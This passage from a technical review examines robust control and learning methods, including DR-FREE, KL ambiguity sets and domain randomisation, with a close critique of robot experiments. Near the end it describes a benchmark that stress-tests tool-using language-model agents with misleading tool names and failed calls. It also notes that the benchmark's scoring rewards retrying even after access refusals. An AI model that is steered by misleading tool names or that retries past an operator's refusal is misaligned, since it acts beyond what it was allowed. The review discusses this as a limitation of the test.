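DR-FREE's solution method no longer works because the objective doesn't include D_KL(q‖q̄), the divergence that the constraint limits. The problem is non-convex and can have several local maxima. Suppose the bridge has a crash rate of 1% under both p and q̄, and the radius is 0.1. Nature chooses q to maximize D_KL(p‖q). It can raise the crash rate in q to 8.05%, which gives a divergence of 0.052, or lower it towards zero. If the rate could reach zero, the divergence would become infinite. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo prevent this by assuming that the ratio q/q̄ stays above some positive limit. With a limit of 0.01, the lowest possible crash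 rate is 0.01%, which gives a second, lower maximum of 0.036.

To find the worst case, they write the objective as the difference of two convex functions and adapt the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best point in the set for that approximation and moves part of the way towards it. They state a theorem that the algorithm converges to a solution, but their proof sketch establishes only convergence to a stationary point. In the bridge example, that could be the lower maximum. It could even be q = p, where the divergence is zero, because the linear approximation is flat there and an algorithm that starts there never moves. Either way, the agent would underestimate the worst case and the guarantee would fail. One precaution is to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the worst result.

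### Errors in the loss

Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Robust Control*, extend DR-FREE to agents that learn their dynamics and rewards from data, and they cover limited errors in the loss. Their approach treats an error in the loss as an error in the dynamics. They add the running total of losses to the state, and model each new total as a normal distribution around the expected value, with standard deviation σ. If the real loss at a step differs from the modelled loss by δ, the mean of this distribution moves by δ, and the KL divergence between the two normal distributions is δ²/(2σ²). Divergences add up across the parts of the state. If no error is larger than Δ, a radius of

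$$\eta+\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

therefore covers both the errors in the loss and the errors in the dynamics that the original radius η covered.

For example, suppose the modelled loss may be wrong by up to 2 minutes per crossing, and σ is 5 minutes. The radius then rises from 0.1 to 0.18 nats. Nature can use all 0.18 nats to raise the crash rate to 11.4%, instead of using some to change the loss. The robot therefore becomes more cautious about crashes because of an unrelated error in the loss.

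The designer has to choose σ. When σ is 1 minute, the same error adds 2 nats instead of 0.08. A large σ keeps the addition small, but the agent then treats every loss as very noisy, which raises its worst-case estimate by σ²/(2α). The theorem is practical only for small errors. If the loss from a crash is really 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the designer would need to add 16,200 nats even with σ at 5. The formula for c̃ in Jesawada and colleagues' proof omits the term ln(p̄/q), which a footnote elsewhere in the paper includes. The omission doesn't affect the rule for the radius.

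### What the free-energy framing adds

Most of the protection in DR-FREE comes from the KL set. If nature can use its whole budget, the policy is the same as that of a KL-based robust planner with three changes: the loss includes ln(p̄/q), every action has an additional penalty of η, and the planner is penalized for departing from the action prior. An engineer with software for KL-based robust control could make these changes and get the same policy. Shafiei and colleagues know of no other method that solves the full problem in its original form, and their contribution is to show that this reduction is possible.

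The framing lets designers control robustness directly in a family of methods that didn't allow it before. When there is no ambiguity and q has a suitable form, the DR-FREE objective is the same as that of maximum diffusion learning. A designer can therefore keep that objective and also choose the set of environments to protect against, which maximum-entropy learning doesn't allow.

The policy's explicit form also lets researchers infer an agent's costs from its behaviour. Shafiei and colleagues approximate the total cost of each action as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to certain points, and find the weights that make the observed actions most probable. This problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. They suggest that psychologists could use a similar approach to estimate a person's ambiguity radius.

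This inference has limits, because the policy depends only on the sum c + η + c̃ for each action, and adding the same amount to every action in a state doesn't change the policy. The robot in the table takes the detour less than 1% of the time. From its choices, an observer could work out that the detour's total cost is about 4.9 higher than the bridge's, but not whether the detour was dangerous, slow or unfamiliar.

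## Robot experiments with the free-energy method

The designer chooses DR-FREE's ambiguity radius, so any test of the method also tests that choice. Shafiei and colleagues ran most of their tests on small wheeled rovers, which they deliberately gave an incorrect model of their own movement.

### Rovers with a biased model

Each rover had to cross a 3-by-2-metre arena and reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The tests took place on the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that researchers operate remotely. Most of the tests used its simulator instead of the physical rovers.

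The rover's state was its position, and at each step it chose one of 25 combinations of horizontal and vertical speed. To collect training data, Shafiei and colleagues drove it with random actions and recorded where it went. They corrupted the data by adding a tenth of the previous position, measured from the centre of the arena, to each new position. The rover's nominal model was a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth function to data and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. They trained it in three stages, adding data at each stage, but more corrupted data could not remove the bias.

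The error was large compared with the rover's movements. One metre from the centre, the bias was 10 cm per step, while the platform's speed limit of 0.2 metres per second means a rover can move at most 0.66 cm in a 0.033-second time step. If the model was right about the random spread of the movement, an error of 10 cm corresponds to about 5 nats. However, the bias was the same for every action, so the model could still predict which speeds would take the rover left and which would take it right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that are wrong about steering.

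The generative model encoded only the goal. It placed the rover at the goal with a standard deviation of 1 cm, whatever the rover did. The loss function penalised distance from the goal and closeness to obstacles and walls.

With DR-FREE, the rover reached the goal from every starting position at all three training stages. An ordinary free-energy agent with the same biased model, which is the same as DR-FREE with a radius of zero, hit the obstacles unless the direct path was clear. Planning 3, 5, 10 or 50 steps ahead did not help it. DR-FREE also succeeded when Shafiei and colleagues rearranged the obstacles and moved the goal.

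The policy also ran on a physical rover, which reached the goal in the run shown. On the hardware, DR-FREE took an average of 0.22 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.04 seconds for the ordinary agent. DR-FREE's average is almost seven times the platform's time step, so a faster robot would need a faster implementation.

Shafiei and colleagues also tested their method for inferring an agent's costs from its behaviour, using the rovers' recorded movements and 16 features of their position. The reconstructed cost map looked much like the real one, and rovers that used it in place of the original costs reached the goal from new starting positions. An existing algorithm for the same purpose, which required dividing the arena into a 50 × 50 grid, did not produce a reasonable map after several attempts.

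### How the radius was set

For the rovers, the radius was

$$\eta(s,a)=\min\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot|s,a)\big),\,100\big\}.$$

Since q encodes the goal, this measures how far the predicted next position is from the goal. Shafiei and colleagues interpret it to mean that the rover becomes more confident as it approaches its destination.

This radius does not estimate the model's error. The bias was zero at the centre of the arena and grew towards the walls, but the radius was smallest at the goal. Moving the goal moves the region of small radius but does not change the model's errors.

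The radius was still large enough for the theoretical guarantee to apply. Shafiei and colleagues checked it against the true dynamics, which the rover did not know, and found that the ambiguity set contained the real environment at every step of the main experiments. A designer who does not know the true dynamics can't make this check, and can't tell from the distance to the goal whether the radius is too small.

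The radius may also have been much larger than necessary. With 50 sampled next states, as in the hardware timing test, a distribution with all its probability on the worst state is only ln 50, or 3.9 nats, from the original. At any larger radius, the algorithm uses only the worst state in the sample. If the model's spread was close to the real one, the radius exceeded 3.9 nats everywhere except within about 7 cm of the goal. For most of the journey, the rover would then have judged each action by its worst sampled result, and the exact radius would not have affected that part of the calculation.

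### Smaller and larger radii

Shafiei and colleagues cut the radius of the ambiguity set by 50% and then by 90%, and the rover with the biased model still reached the goal. After the 90% cut, the real environment was sometimes outside the set, so the method can work even when its guarantee does not apply. With a radius of zero, the rover sometimes failed.

They then repeated the tests with a correct model.

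| Radius | Biased model | Correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or cut by 50% or 90% | Reached the goal | Reached the goal |
| Zero | Sometimes failed | Reached the goal |

This is the most informative of the rover experiments. The agent with zero radius failed only when its model was wrong, and a positive radius prevented the failures. The comparison supports the claim that DR-FREE protected the rover against this particular model error.

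It's less clear how. Shafiei and colleagues say the ordinary agent ignored the obstacles because its divergence from the generative model far outweighed the obstacle penalty. Their settings are consistent with this. One metre from the goal, a full-speed step towards it lowers the divergence by about 66 nats, while a single step changes the penalty for any one obstacle by at most about 3. But this pull towards the goal comes from the generative model, so it should be about as strong when the nominal model is correct, yet the ordinary agent avoided the obstacles in that case. The same pull is part of DR-FREE's cost of ambiguity. Something else in the calculation must have made the difference, and the published results do not identify it.

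When Shafiei and colleagues increased the radius by 50%, the policy sent a rover just to the right of the middle obstacle straight towards the goal and into the obstacle. With the original radius, the rover would most likely have driven towards the bottom of the arena and passed the obstacle. The researchers attribute the change to DR-FREE adding the radius to the cost of each action. Actions that took the rover closer to the goal had the smallest radius, and this advantage outweighed the obstacle penalty.

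The test removed the cap of 100 as well as increasing the radius by 50%. With the cap, a rover far from the goal has the same radius for every action, so the radius cancels when the policy is normalised. If the model's spread was close to the real one, this happens beyond about 44 cm from the goal. Without the cap, the radius favours moves towards the goal at any distance. Removing the cap may therefore have done as much harm as the increase, so the test does not show that DR-FREE fails whenever the radius is 50% too large.

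### Maximum diffusion on the same task

Because DR-FREE is closely related to maximum diffusion learning, Shafiei and colleagues compared the two on the rover task, using the biased model and the original code for maximum diffusion. They varied how many steps maximum diffusion planned ahead and how many possible paths it sampled, running each combination 12 times.

The results depended heavily on these settings. At the shortest planning horizons, maximum diffusion reached the goal in only 25% to about 40% of runs. It succeeded every time with some longer horizons, such as 20 steps with 50 samples. Even longer horizons lowered the success rate, possibly because errors in the model accumulate over a long plan. More samples helped. In some successful runs the rover moved erratically near the goal, and Shafiei and colleagues suspect the wrong model caused this too.

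The direct comparison used a horizon of 2, where maximum diffusion did worst. It reached the goal only when the direct path was clear. DR-FREE, with a generative model computed from the same settings, reached the goal consistently, even with the number of samples cut from 50 to 10.

There is a case for giving maximum diffusion a horizon of 2. DR-FREE planned a single step ahead, so the two methods had similar foresight, which makes it easier to see what the ambiguity set adds. But an engineer who wants to get a rover across the arena would compare each method at its best settings, where both succeed every time. Maximum diffusion was also faster in the hardware timing test, where it used a horizon of 20. It needed 0.02 seconds per action and 637 steps, compared with 0.22 seconds and 763 steps for DR-FREE.

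DR-FREE succeeds here without the designer having to find the right horizon. This is an advantage if trial runs are expensive, since a designer with a wrong model may not be able to tell in advance that 20 steps is a good horizon and 50 is too long. But the designer has to choose a radius instead.

### A simulated four-legged robot

The rover has only two position coordinates, so Shafiei and colleagues also tested DR-FREE on the "Ant", a standard four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Ant has 29 state variables and 8 actions. The task is to move forward for 1,000 steps, and an episode ends early if the Ant's body gets too low or too high.

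The model in this test was wrong only because a neural network had learned it from 10,000 observations of random movement, which include little of what the Ant does when it walks well. Nobody altered the physics or corrupted the data, so the error is closer to how models go wrong in practice than an artificial bias would be.

Each method ran 30 times. One of them was model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a popular planner that samples many action sequences and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

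| Method | Episodes that ended in failure |
|---|---|
| DR-FREE | 0% |
| Ordinary free-energy agent (radius zero) | 6% |
| Maximum diffusion | 20% |
| MPPI | 23% |

The second row is the best test of robustness, because its agent differs from DR-FREE only in the radius. But a 6% failure rate over 30 episodes is about two failures. If two failures occurred at random among the two methods' 60 episodes, both would be the ordinary agent's about a quarter of the time. Even with no failures in 30 episodes, DR-FREE's true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

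The total reward gives clearer evidence. DR-FREE's average was higher than every other method's average plus one standard deviation. However, the radius was again a distance from the goal, in this case the divergence between a forward speed of about 1 metre per second and the speed the model predicted for each action. This gave DR-FREE an extra incentive to move forward at close to that speed, which the other three methods did not have and which may partly explain its higher reward.

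Shafiei and colleagues took most settings for maximum diffusion and MPPI from earlier Ant experiments, but set the horizon to 2 for both methods to match their rover comparison. Given the rover results, that horizon would probably put maximum diffusion at a disadvantage.

### Learned models and a real robot arm

In the rover and Ant experiments, the agent received its model and loss function before it acted. Jesawada and colleagues combined DR-FREE with maximum diffusion so that an agent could learn the model and loss function from its own experience. At each step, the agent takes the next-state distribution that its neural network predicts, makes it as random as possible within a KL limit, and uses the result as the generative model. For a normal distribution, this increases the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. With a single state variable and a limit of 0.1 nats, for example, the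 variance rises by about 77%.

Jesawada and colleagues first tested this on the simulated half-cheetah, with random noise added to the reward. After training, the new method reached the target in 18 of 20 runs, while maximum diffusion reached it in 6 of 20. A difference this large is very unlikely to come from chance variation between runs. But they do not report how many separately trained agents the 20 runs represent, and agents trained separately with the same method can differ quite a lot in quality.

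The researchers had every controller plan one step ahead to isolate the effect of robustness. This horizon is even shorter than the one at which maximum diffusion did worst on the rover task, so the 6 successes are poor evidence of how well maximum diffusion can do on the half-cheetah.

In the next task, a simulated Franka arm, a robot arm with a gripper, had to pick up a block and carry it past an obstacle. Over 20 training runs, the arm learned to get within the required 5 cm of its goal. Jesawada and colleagues then transferred what the arm had learned in simulation to a real Franka Research 3 without further training. The real arm picked up a cube and put it down at a second location. It took a direct path when the way was clear and lifted the cube over the obstacle when there was one.

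This is the only published test of the method in which a model from a simulator was used on a real robot with different dynamics. It shows that such a transfer is possible, but Jesawada and colleagues describe only two representative runs. They do not report how many runs succeeded or failed, or compare the method with any other. They attribute the choice between the two paths to the attraction of the goal and the penalty near obstacles. An ordinary planner has both, so it might have moved the arm the same way.

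### Scaling the radius

Jesawada and colleagues also measured how performance depends on the radius. They multiplied it by a range of factors in a pick-and-place task with obstacles and ran five trials with each factor. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the goal and always stayed at least 7 cm from the centre of every obstacle.

| Factor applied to the radius | Success rate | Average cost (lowest = 1) |
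|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 60% | 9.50 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 56.8 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 148 |

The robot did not need a positive radius to succeed in this task, but a positive radius nearly halved the cost. Any factor between 0.5 and 1 seems to work well, so the designer doesn't have to find the radius very precisely. The success rates are rough because each comes from only five trials. One failure lowers the rate from 100% to 80%, and a controller that fails 40% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time. The decline at very large factors is too big to be due to chance, and the cost rises steadily as the success rate falls.

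Jesawada and colleagues describe factors above 1 as more conservative. Yet they report that with larger factors the robot became more goal-seeking, responded less to obstacles and collided more often.

A likely reason is that the radius was again a divergence from the goal, this time without a cap. A radius that grows with distance from the goal works like an extra reward for approaching it. But the worst-case part of the cost stops growing once the radius reaches 3.9 nats with 50 sampled next states, or 6.9 nats with 1,000. Beyond that point, scaling up the radius only strengthens the incentive to approach the goal.

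This is an inference from the formulas, and no published experiment tests it directly. If it is right, the drop in cost from 1.87 to about 1 might come from planning for the worst case, from the additional attraction of the goal, or from both. Giving the non-robust agent the same goal term as an ordinary action cost could separate the two effects. So could running DR-FREE with the same radius for every action, which removes the attraction but keeps the ambiguity set.

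The goal term cannot explain why the rovers avoided obstacles, because Shafiei and colleagues attribute the ordinary agent's crashes to too strong a pull towards the goal. In the rover experiment, the cap would also have cancelled the radius over most of the arena. The goal term more plausibly explains results that depend on speed or distance, such as the Ant's total reward.

### A pendulum with an uncertain generative model

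Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo tested their version of the method, which places the ambiguity set around the generative model, on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to bring upright and keep there. The generative model described the desired state, upright and at rest. They set the radius by hand, as

$$\eta=0.3+0.02\,\omega^2+0.01\,u^2,$$

where ω is the pendulum's angular velocity and u is the motor's torque. The reasoning is that the generative model is less certain when the pendulum moves fast or needs a strong push. Within the limits they set on speed and torque, the radius ranges from 0.3 to about 0.9 nats.

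The controller stabilised the pendulum upright, as shown by the average and spread of 100 simulations. The random disturbances were fairly large, but the motor could produce a torque of 3 newton-metres, while gravity exerts at most 2.45 newton-metres on this pendulum. The controller could therefore push it straight up without first swinging it back and forth.

The experiment shows that the algorithm can produce a working controller. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo report no comparison with a radius of zero or with another method, so the experiment does not show whether the ambiguity set was useful. It also does not test a mismatch in dynamics, because this version of the method requires the true dynamics.

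In this version, the radius affects the policy only through the worst generative model in the set. It is unrelated to distance from a goal and is not a separate penalty on actions. An experiment that varied this radius would therefore be easier to interpret than the scaling test on the arm.

### Who has tested the method

All of these experiments come from one group of collaborators. Giovanni Russo is an author of all three papers, and Hozefa Jesawada is an author of both papers on ambiguity in the environment. No independent replication appears to have been published as of December 2026. Replication should be feasible, because Shafiei and colleagues released their code, training data and trained models, and the Robotarium is open to outside researchers.

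The most useful replication would set the radius from measured model errors. In the rover experiment, for example, a researcher could drive the rover for a few minutes with an accurate position sensor, measure how far its movements differ from the model's predictions in each part of the arena, and use those errors to set the radius. At 1 metre from the centre, the radius would then be roughly 5 nats instead of as much as 100. If DR-FREE still avoided the obstacles, that would be much better evidence that its protection comes from allowing for model errors. Neither of the 2026 papers provides a method for estimating the radius.

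## Comparisons of robust and ordinary reinforcement learning

The agents in the DR-FREE experiments planned each action using a model of their environment. Many robots instead learn a policy in advance, by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers have proposed several ways to make that training robust, but the evidence is mixed on whether the resulting agents cope better with changed conditions.

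Two influential methods appeared in 2017. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, one agent learns to control a simulated robot while a second learns to push it off course. EPOpt, by Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues, draws many versions of a simulator at random but trains the policy only on the worst runs, for example the worst 10%. Both methods produced policies that coped better than ordinary ones with changes in properties such as mass. A year later, Charles Packer and colleagues compared EPOpt and another specialised method with ordinary algorithms on several simulated tasks, and found that the ordinary algorithms often generalised as well or better.

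### A benchmark with more than sixty tasks

Developers of robust methods have tended to test them on a few tasks of their own choosing. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, tried to fix this with a shared set of over sixty simulated tasks, which include walking robots, robot arms in a kitchen and teams of agents that each control part of one body. The benchmark can interfere with an agent in three places:

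- It can falsify the state or the reward that the agent observes.
- It can alter the agent's action before the action takes effect.
- It can change the environment itself, for example by increasing gravity, lengthening a robot's legs or adding a second arm that gets in the way.

The interference can be random noise, a lasting shift or the work of an adversary.

Gu and colleagues first tested two ordinary algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), on the simulated half-cheetah, adding random noise to the observed state or to the actions. Scores fell quickly as the noise increased, and PPO did worst when the noise appeared only after training. Teams of agents also did worse under noise, though less so when it affected only some members.

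The robust algorithms had problems too. OMPO, a method for changing dynamics, did much worse on a four-legged robot when gravity varied between normal and double strength. In two robot-arm tasks, a method called RSC kept its reward steadier than two others, ATLA and DBC. However, these tasks suited RSC because they changed two features together, such as an object's position and colour, and RSC's developers designed it to resist misleading correlations of this kind. Two of the benchmark's authors had also helped develop RSC. ATLA's developers had trained it against false observations, a different problem.

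Gu and colleagues tested the ordinary and robust algorithms on different tasks, so their results don't establish whether robust training beats ordinary training. They also trained and tested the robust algorithms under the same disturbances. The robust algorithms' scores therefore measure how well they learn in a disturbed environment, and give little evidence of how they cope with a new one.

Some disturbance in training may even be helpful. One algorithm for tasks with safety limits, PCRPO, scored higher with noise than without it.

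### Letting the radius grow during training

*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) compares ordinary and robust agents on the same tasks. The robust agents use a KL ambiguity set, and a neural network estimates the number α in the duality formula for each state and action. A large ambiguity set radius at the start of training can make every action look bad, so the method starts with a small radius and increases it as the agent improves.

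The method uses α to decide how fast to go, because α is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius. For the delivery robot's bridge, α is about 46 at a radius of 0.1 nats, so increasing the radius by 0.01 adds about 0.46 minutes to the worst-case loss. After each round of training, the new radius is

$$\eta_{\text{new}}=\eta-\lambda\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\alpha+2c\,(\eta-\eta_{\text{target}})\Big),$$

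where ᾱ is the average α in recent experience, λ is a step size and c sets the strength of the pull towards the target. The radius grows quickly when extra robustness is cheap, and stops or shrinks when it is expensive. It stops changing when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens below the target radius whenever ᾱ is positive.

Satheesh and colleagues trained each agent in an undisturbed simulator and then tested it with noisy observations, random actions or altered physics. The table gives average scores for PPO when the physics parameters varied at random by up to 10% and by up to 50%. The target radius was 1 nat.

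| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO (10% / 50%) | Fixed radius of 1 nat | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,468 / 386 | 1,517 / 478 | 2,339 / 935 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,625 / 611 | 477 / 293 | 2,015 / 636 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,083 / 416 | 529 / 267 | 1,280 / 474 |
| Humanoid | 133 / 127 | 132 / 128 | 216 / 215 |

With a fixed radius, the walker and the hopper did much worse than with ordinary training, even under the kind of change the method is meant to protect against. The self-paced radius did best in every row. Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over the alternatives across all their tests. Some individual differences could be due to chance, since each average comes from only five training runs.

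Much of the gain seems to come from better learning rather than greater robustness. As the changes in physics increased from 10% to 50%, the walker's score fell by 62% with ordinary PPO and by 68% with the self-paced radius. The hopper's score fell by 62% and 63%, respectively. Only the half-cheetah's score clearly fell less with the self-paced radius, by 60% compared with 74% for ordinary PPO. The choice of learning algorithm could also matter more than the radius. Under the 10% changes, ordinary SAC scored 4,130 with the walker, about twice the score of PPO with a self-paced radius.

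The ambiguity set is also a problem in these simulators, because the current state and action determine the next state exactly. A KL set can't add new outcomes, so it contains only the nominal model, whatever its radius. Solving the robust problem exactly would therefore be the same as ordinary training, and the correct α would be zero. But an agent whose network estimates a positive α subtracts a penalty from its rewards. The differences between the agents probably come from approximations like this one rather than from protection against a known set of environments.

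A learned model that predicts a distribution over next states avoids this problem. PETS, a popular planning method, uses several neural networks that each predict such a distribution. *DR-PETS* (Jesawada, Acernese et al., 2025) extends PETS to plan against adversarial changes.

### Domain randomisation

Robotics mostly relies on domain randomisation. The designer lists the simulator properties that might be wrong, such as masses, friction or the position of a camera, and chooses a range for each. The training program draws new values from these ranges, usually at the start of each episode, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then improves the policy's average result.

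Suppose the delivery robot's designer doesn't know the crash rate on the bridge and draws it uniformly between 0 and 5% during training. The average is 2.5%, below the break-even rate of 3%, so the robot learns to take the bridge. A worst-case planner with the same range would plan for 5% and take the detour. If the designer widens the range to 10%, the average rises to 5% and the robot learns to take the detour too, even if the true rate is 1%. Domain randomisation can therefore also be too cautious, but it takes a wider range than worst-case planning does.

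The method is popular partly because it is easy to use. It doesn't require searching for the worst environment, it works with almost any learning algorithm, and engineers can run many simulators in parallel. It can also cover changes in observations and starting conditions.

In a typical result, *GzDRL* (2026) compares two policies for a simulated quadrotor balancing a pendulum. One trained with mass, inertia and motor delays randomised by up to 10%, and the other trained with fixed physics. In 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the randomised policy averaged 643 and the fixed-physics policy averaged 440. During training, the randomised policy scored slightly lower, with 398 compared with 428. The test varied the physics in the same way as the training, which favours randomisation.

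Theory supports domain randomisation mainly in simple settings. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes an earlier bound on the sim-to-real gap for an agent trained uniformly across N candidate simulators. The bound grows as N³ log N, so increasing N tenfold makes it more than a thousand times larger. One reason is that uniform randomisation ignores data from the real system. The paper instead studies fitting the distribution of simulators to recorded real data before training.

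Results are more precise for linear quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the loss is quadratic. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares randomisation with worst-case control when the designer estimates the system from data. With a well-chosen distribution, the randomised controller's excess loss shrinks at the best possible rate as data accumulates. Worst-case control does better when data is scarce, because it can keep a system stable even if the estimates are crude. This suggests using worst-case methods early and randomisation once the designer has more data.

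*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary gradient descent finds the controller with the lowest average cost over a sample of systems, provided the systems are similar enough. Even in the most favourable case, the matrices that describe any two of the systems can differ by only about two millionths after rescaling. Engineers routinely vary parameters by 5% or 10%, so the theorem doesn't explain why the method works for them. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses a different algorithm, which keeps the system stable and lowers the average cost at each step, but it too needs a further condition to guarantee that it reaches the best controller.

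### Results on real robots

Designers who are unsure of the real parameters tend to choose wide ranges for them. According to *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), this leads to "robust but inefficient" behaviour on real robots. The paper proposes letting the policy keep adapting after deployment, within safety limits.

A randomisation range that is too wide can also make a policy fail completely. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained controllers to swing up a pendulum attached to a motorised cart. Their first controller worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor from −6.5 to +9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds and broke a plastic wheel. They then smoothed the motor commands and tried several kinds of randomisation. The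 table compares controllers trained with gradually widening ranges to controllers trained without randomisation.

| Parameters varied in training | Successes in simulation under the strongest noise | Worked on the real cart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 or 83 of 100 | No |
| Three motor parameters, by up to 5% | 100 of 100 | Yes |
| Four parameters, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | No |
| All physical parameters, by up to 10% | 88 of 100 | No |

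Gradual widening was important. When the four-parameter controller trained on the full range from the start, it never got the pendulum upright, even in an undisturbed simulator. Xu and Tran think the wider ranges may have included unrealistic systems, since their laboratory is stable and their model was already accurate. A separate controller, which only had to keep the pendulum upright, worked on the real cart without any randomisation. Xu and Tran describe the evidence as limited. They did not repeat the successful configuration with other settings, so it is unclear whether its success came from the range, the choice of parameters or luck.

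Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, with more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model learned five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, from 100 simulated demonstrations of each. It then performed them on a real two-armed robot without any real training data.

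| What varied in the simulator | Average success in simulated tests | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 22% | 8% |
| Lighting | 26% | 13% |
| Background | 27% | 15% |
| Camera position | 33% | 21% |
| Table height | 39% | 27% |
| All five | 53% | 38% |

Randomising the camera position and table height helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that this trains the model to relate camera images to the movements it should make. An ambiguity set around the transition model would not include a shifted camera, one of the most useful changes. In a separate test, extreme errors in simulated gravity, friction and bounciness did less harm than unrealistic images.

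Jin and colleagues also compared drawing a new camera position or background once per episode with drawing one for every image. Drawing one for every image raised the real-world success rate by about 6 percentage points on average. A real camera doesn't jump between images, so this variation is unrealistic in the same way as the variation a rectangular ambiguity set allows, but here it improved the policy.

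Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance even without randomisation. A slightly different version of the model succeeded in 5.6% of real trials when trained by imitation alone. Further training by reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore become much more robust than one that only copies demonstrations.

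Neither of these hardware studies included a policy trained for the worst case, although Da and colleagues list distributionally robust learning among the main approaches to unknown but bounded changes in dynamics. Direct comparisons on hardware are rare. In 2021, Allen Ren and Anirudha Majumdar tested DRAGEN, a method that generates difficult training environments within a Wasserstein ball around the original ones. On a real robot arm, policies trained with DRAGEN grasped objects more successfully than policies trained with domain randomisation. The test varied the objects, so it doesn't show which approach copes better when the dynamics differ from those in training.

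### Language models that use tools

Language-model agents face a similar gap between training and use. They often call tools, such as search engines or databases, and developers usually test them with clear requests and tools that always work. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) disturbed 199 such test tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented software fault or on published research.

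Some disturbances changed the wording of the request or a tool's description, for example by adding typos. Others added a second tool with the same name, or gave the wrong tool an attractive name, such as one ending in "Fast". The last group made the agent's first tool call fail, for example with a timeout, to test whether its next attempt was correct.

Across 21 models, changes in wording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while misleading information about tools lowered it by roughly 40 points and failed tool calls lowered it by roughly 30. Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of one model lost 40 points when tool calls failed, compared with 30 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

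Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomisation to a model with 3 billion parameters. They used an existing reinforcement-learning recipe but replaced its 4,000 training examples with disturbed ones. They left failed tool calls out of the training disturbances to test whether robustness would carry over to a kind of disturbance the model had not been trained on.

| Disturbance in the test | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after randomised training |
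|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Changed wording | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Extra or duplicate tools | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading information about tools | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| First tool call fails | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Accuracy across all disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, with no measurable loss on undisturbed ones. The model improved most in the category where it had done worst. Training for average performance can therefore also improve worst-case performance, if the training examples include the worst case.

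The improvement on failed calls came from retrying more often. The model gave up without a second call 380 times after ordinary training and about 240 times after randomised training, but it made about 34 more wrong calls after the randomised training. The scoring favours retrying, because a correct second attempt earns full credit whatever the error was. Some of the simulated errors are access refusals, and operators don't always want an agent to retry after a refusal. The tasks also end after a single request, so the benchmark doesn't measure how errors build up over a long job.

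As with the robot arms, reinforcement learning was more robust than imitation. A model trained to copy correct tool calls lost 58 points when calls failed, while a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning on the same undisturbed examples lost 32. No model in the study trained on a worst-case objective.

### How well simulated tests predict real results

Jin and colleagues' results are encouraging for simulation. They tested ten combinations of randomised features, including the seven in the table above, and the combinations ranked in the same order by average success in simulation as on the real robot. But the simulated success rates were too high. With all five features randomised, the model hit a block with a hammer in 49% of simulated trials but only 11.5% of real ones.

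Simulated tests were much less informative for Xu and Tran's cart. The controllers trained without randomisation succeeded in over 80% of the noisiest simulations, yet could not bring the real pendulum close to upright. The difference is probably because Jin and colleagues' simulated tests varied the same things that differed in reality, such as lighting and camera position, while the noise in Xu and Tran's tests did not reproduce whatever was wrong with their model. Designers can use a simulated benchmark to compare how well two policies handle a given disturbance, but not to determine whether the real environment will contain that disturbance.

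Benchmarks tend to draw disturbances at random and report the average score, whereas worst-case methods optimise performance under the most harmful disturbances. Gu and colleagues had a language model choose false observations for a simulated robot, and these lowered PPO's score more than random noise from the same range did. A policy that passes a random test can therefore still fail badly under a disturbance of the same size that is chosen deliberately. A worst-case policy may also score poorly on average while doing better in the few cases it trained for.

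Overlap between training and test disturbances can also make a method look better than it is. When Zhou and colleagues trained their small model only on changed wording and extra tools, its accuracy with misleading tool information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included misleading information in a training set of the same size, accuracy rose to 30.3%. Nearly two thirds of the 11.5-point gain therefore depended on training on the kind of disturbance used in the test.

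## Tests on prediction tasks and language-model training

Prediction tasks let researchers test robust methods on changes that nobody designed, such as applying a model of incomes in California to people in Puerto Rico. In tests that disturb a simulator or a tool, researchers choose the change themselves. Prediction tasks also have large samples, often thousands of cases from each place, so researchers can measure small differences in accuracy.

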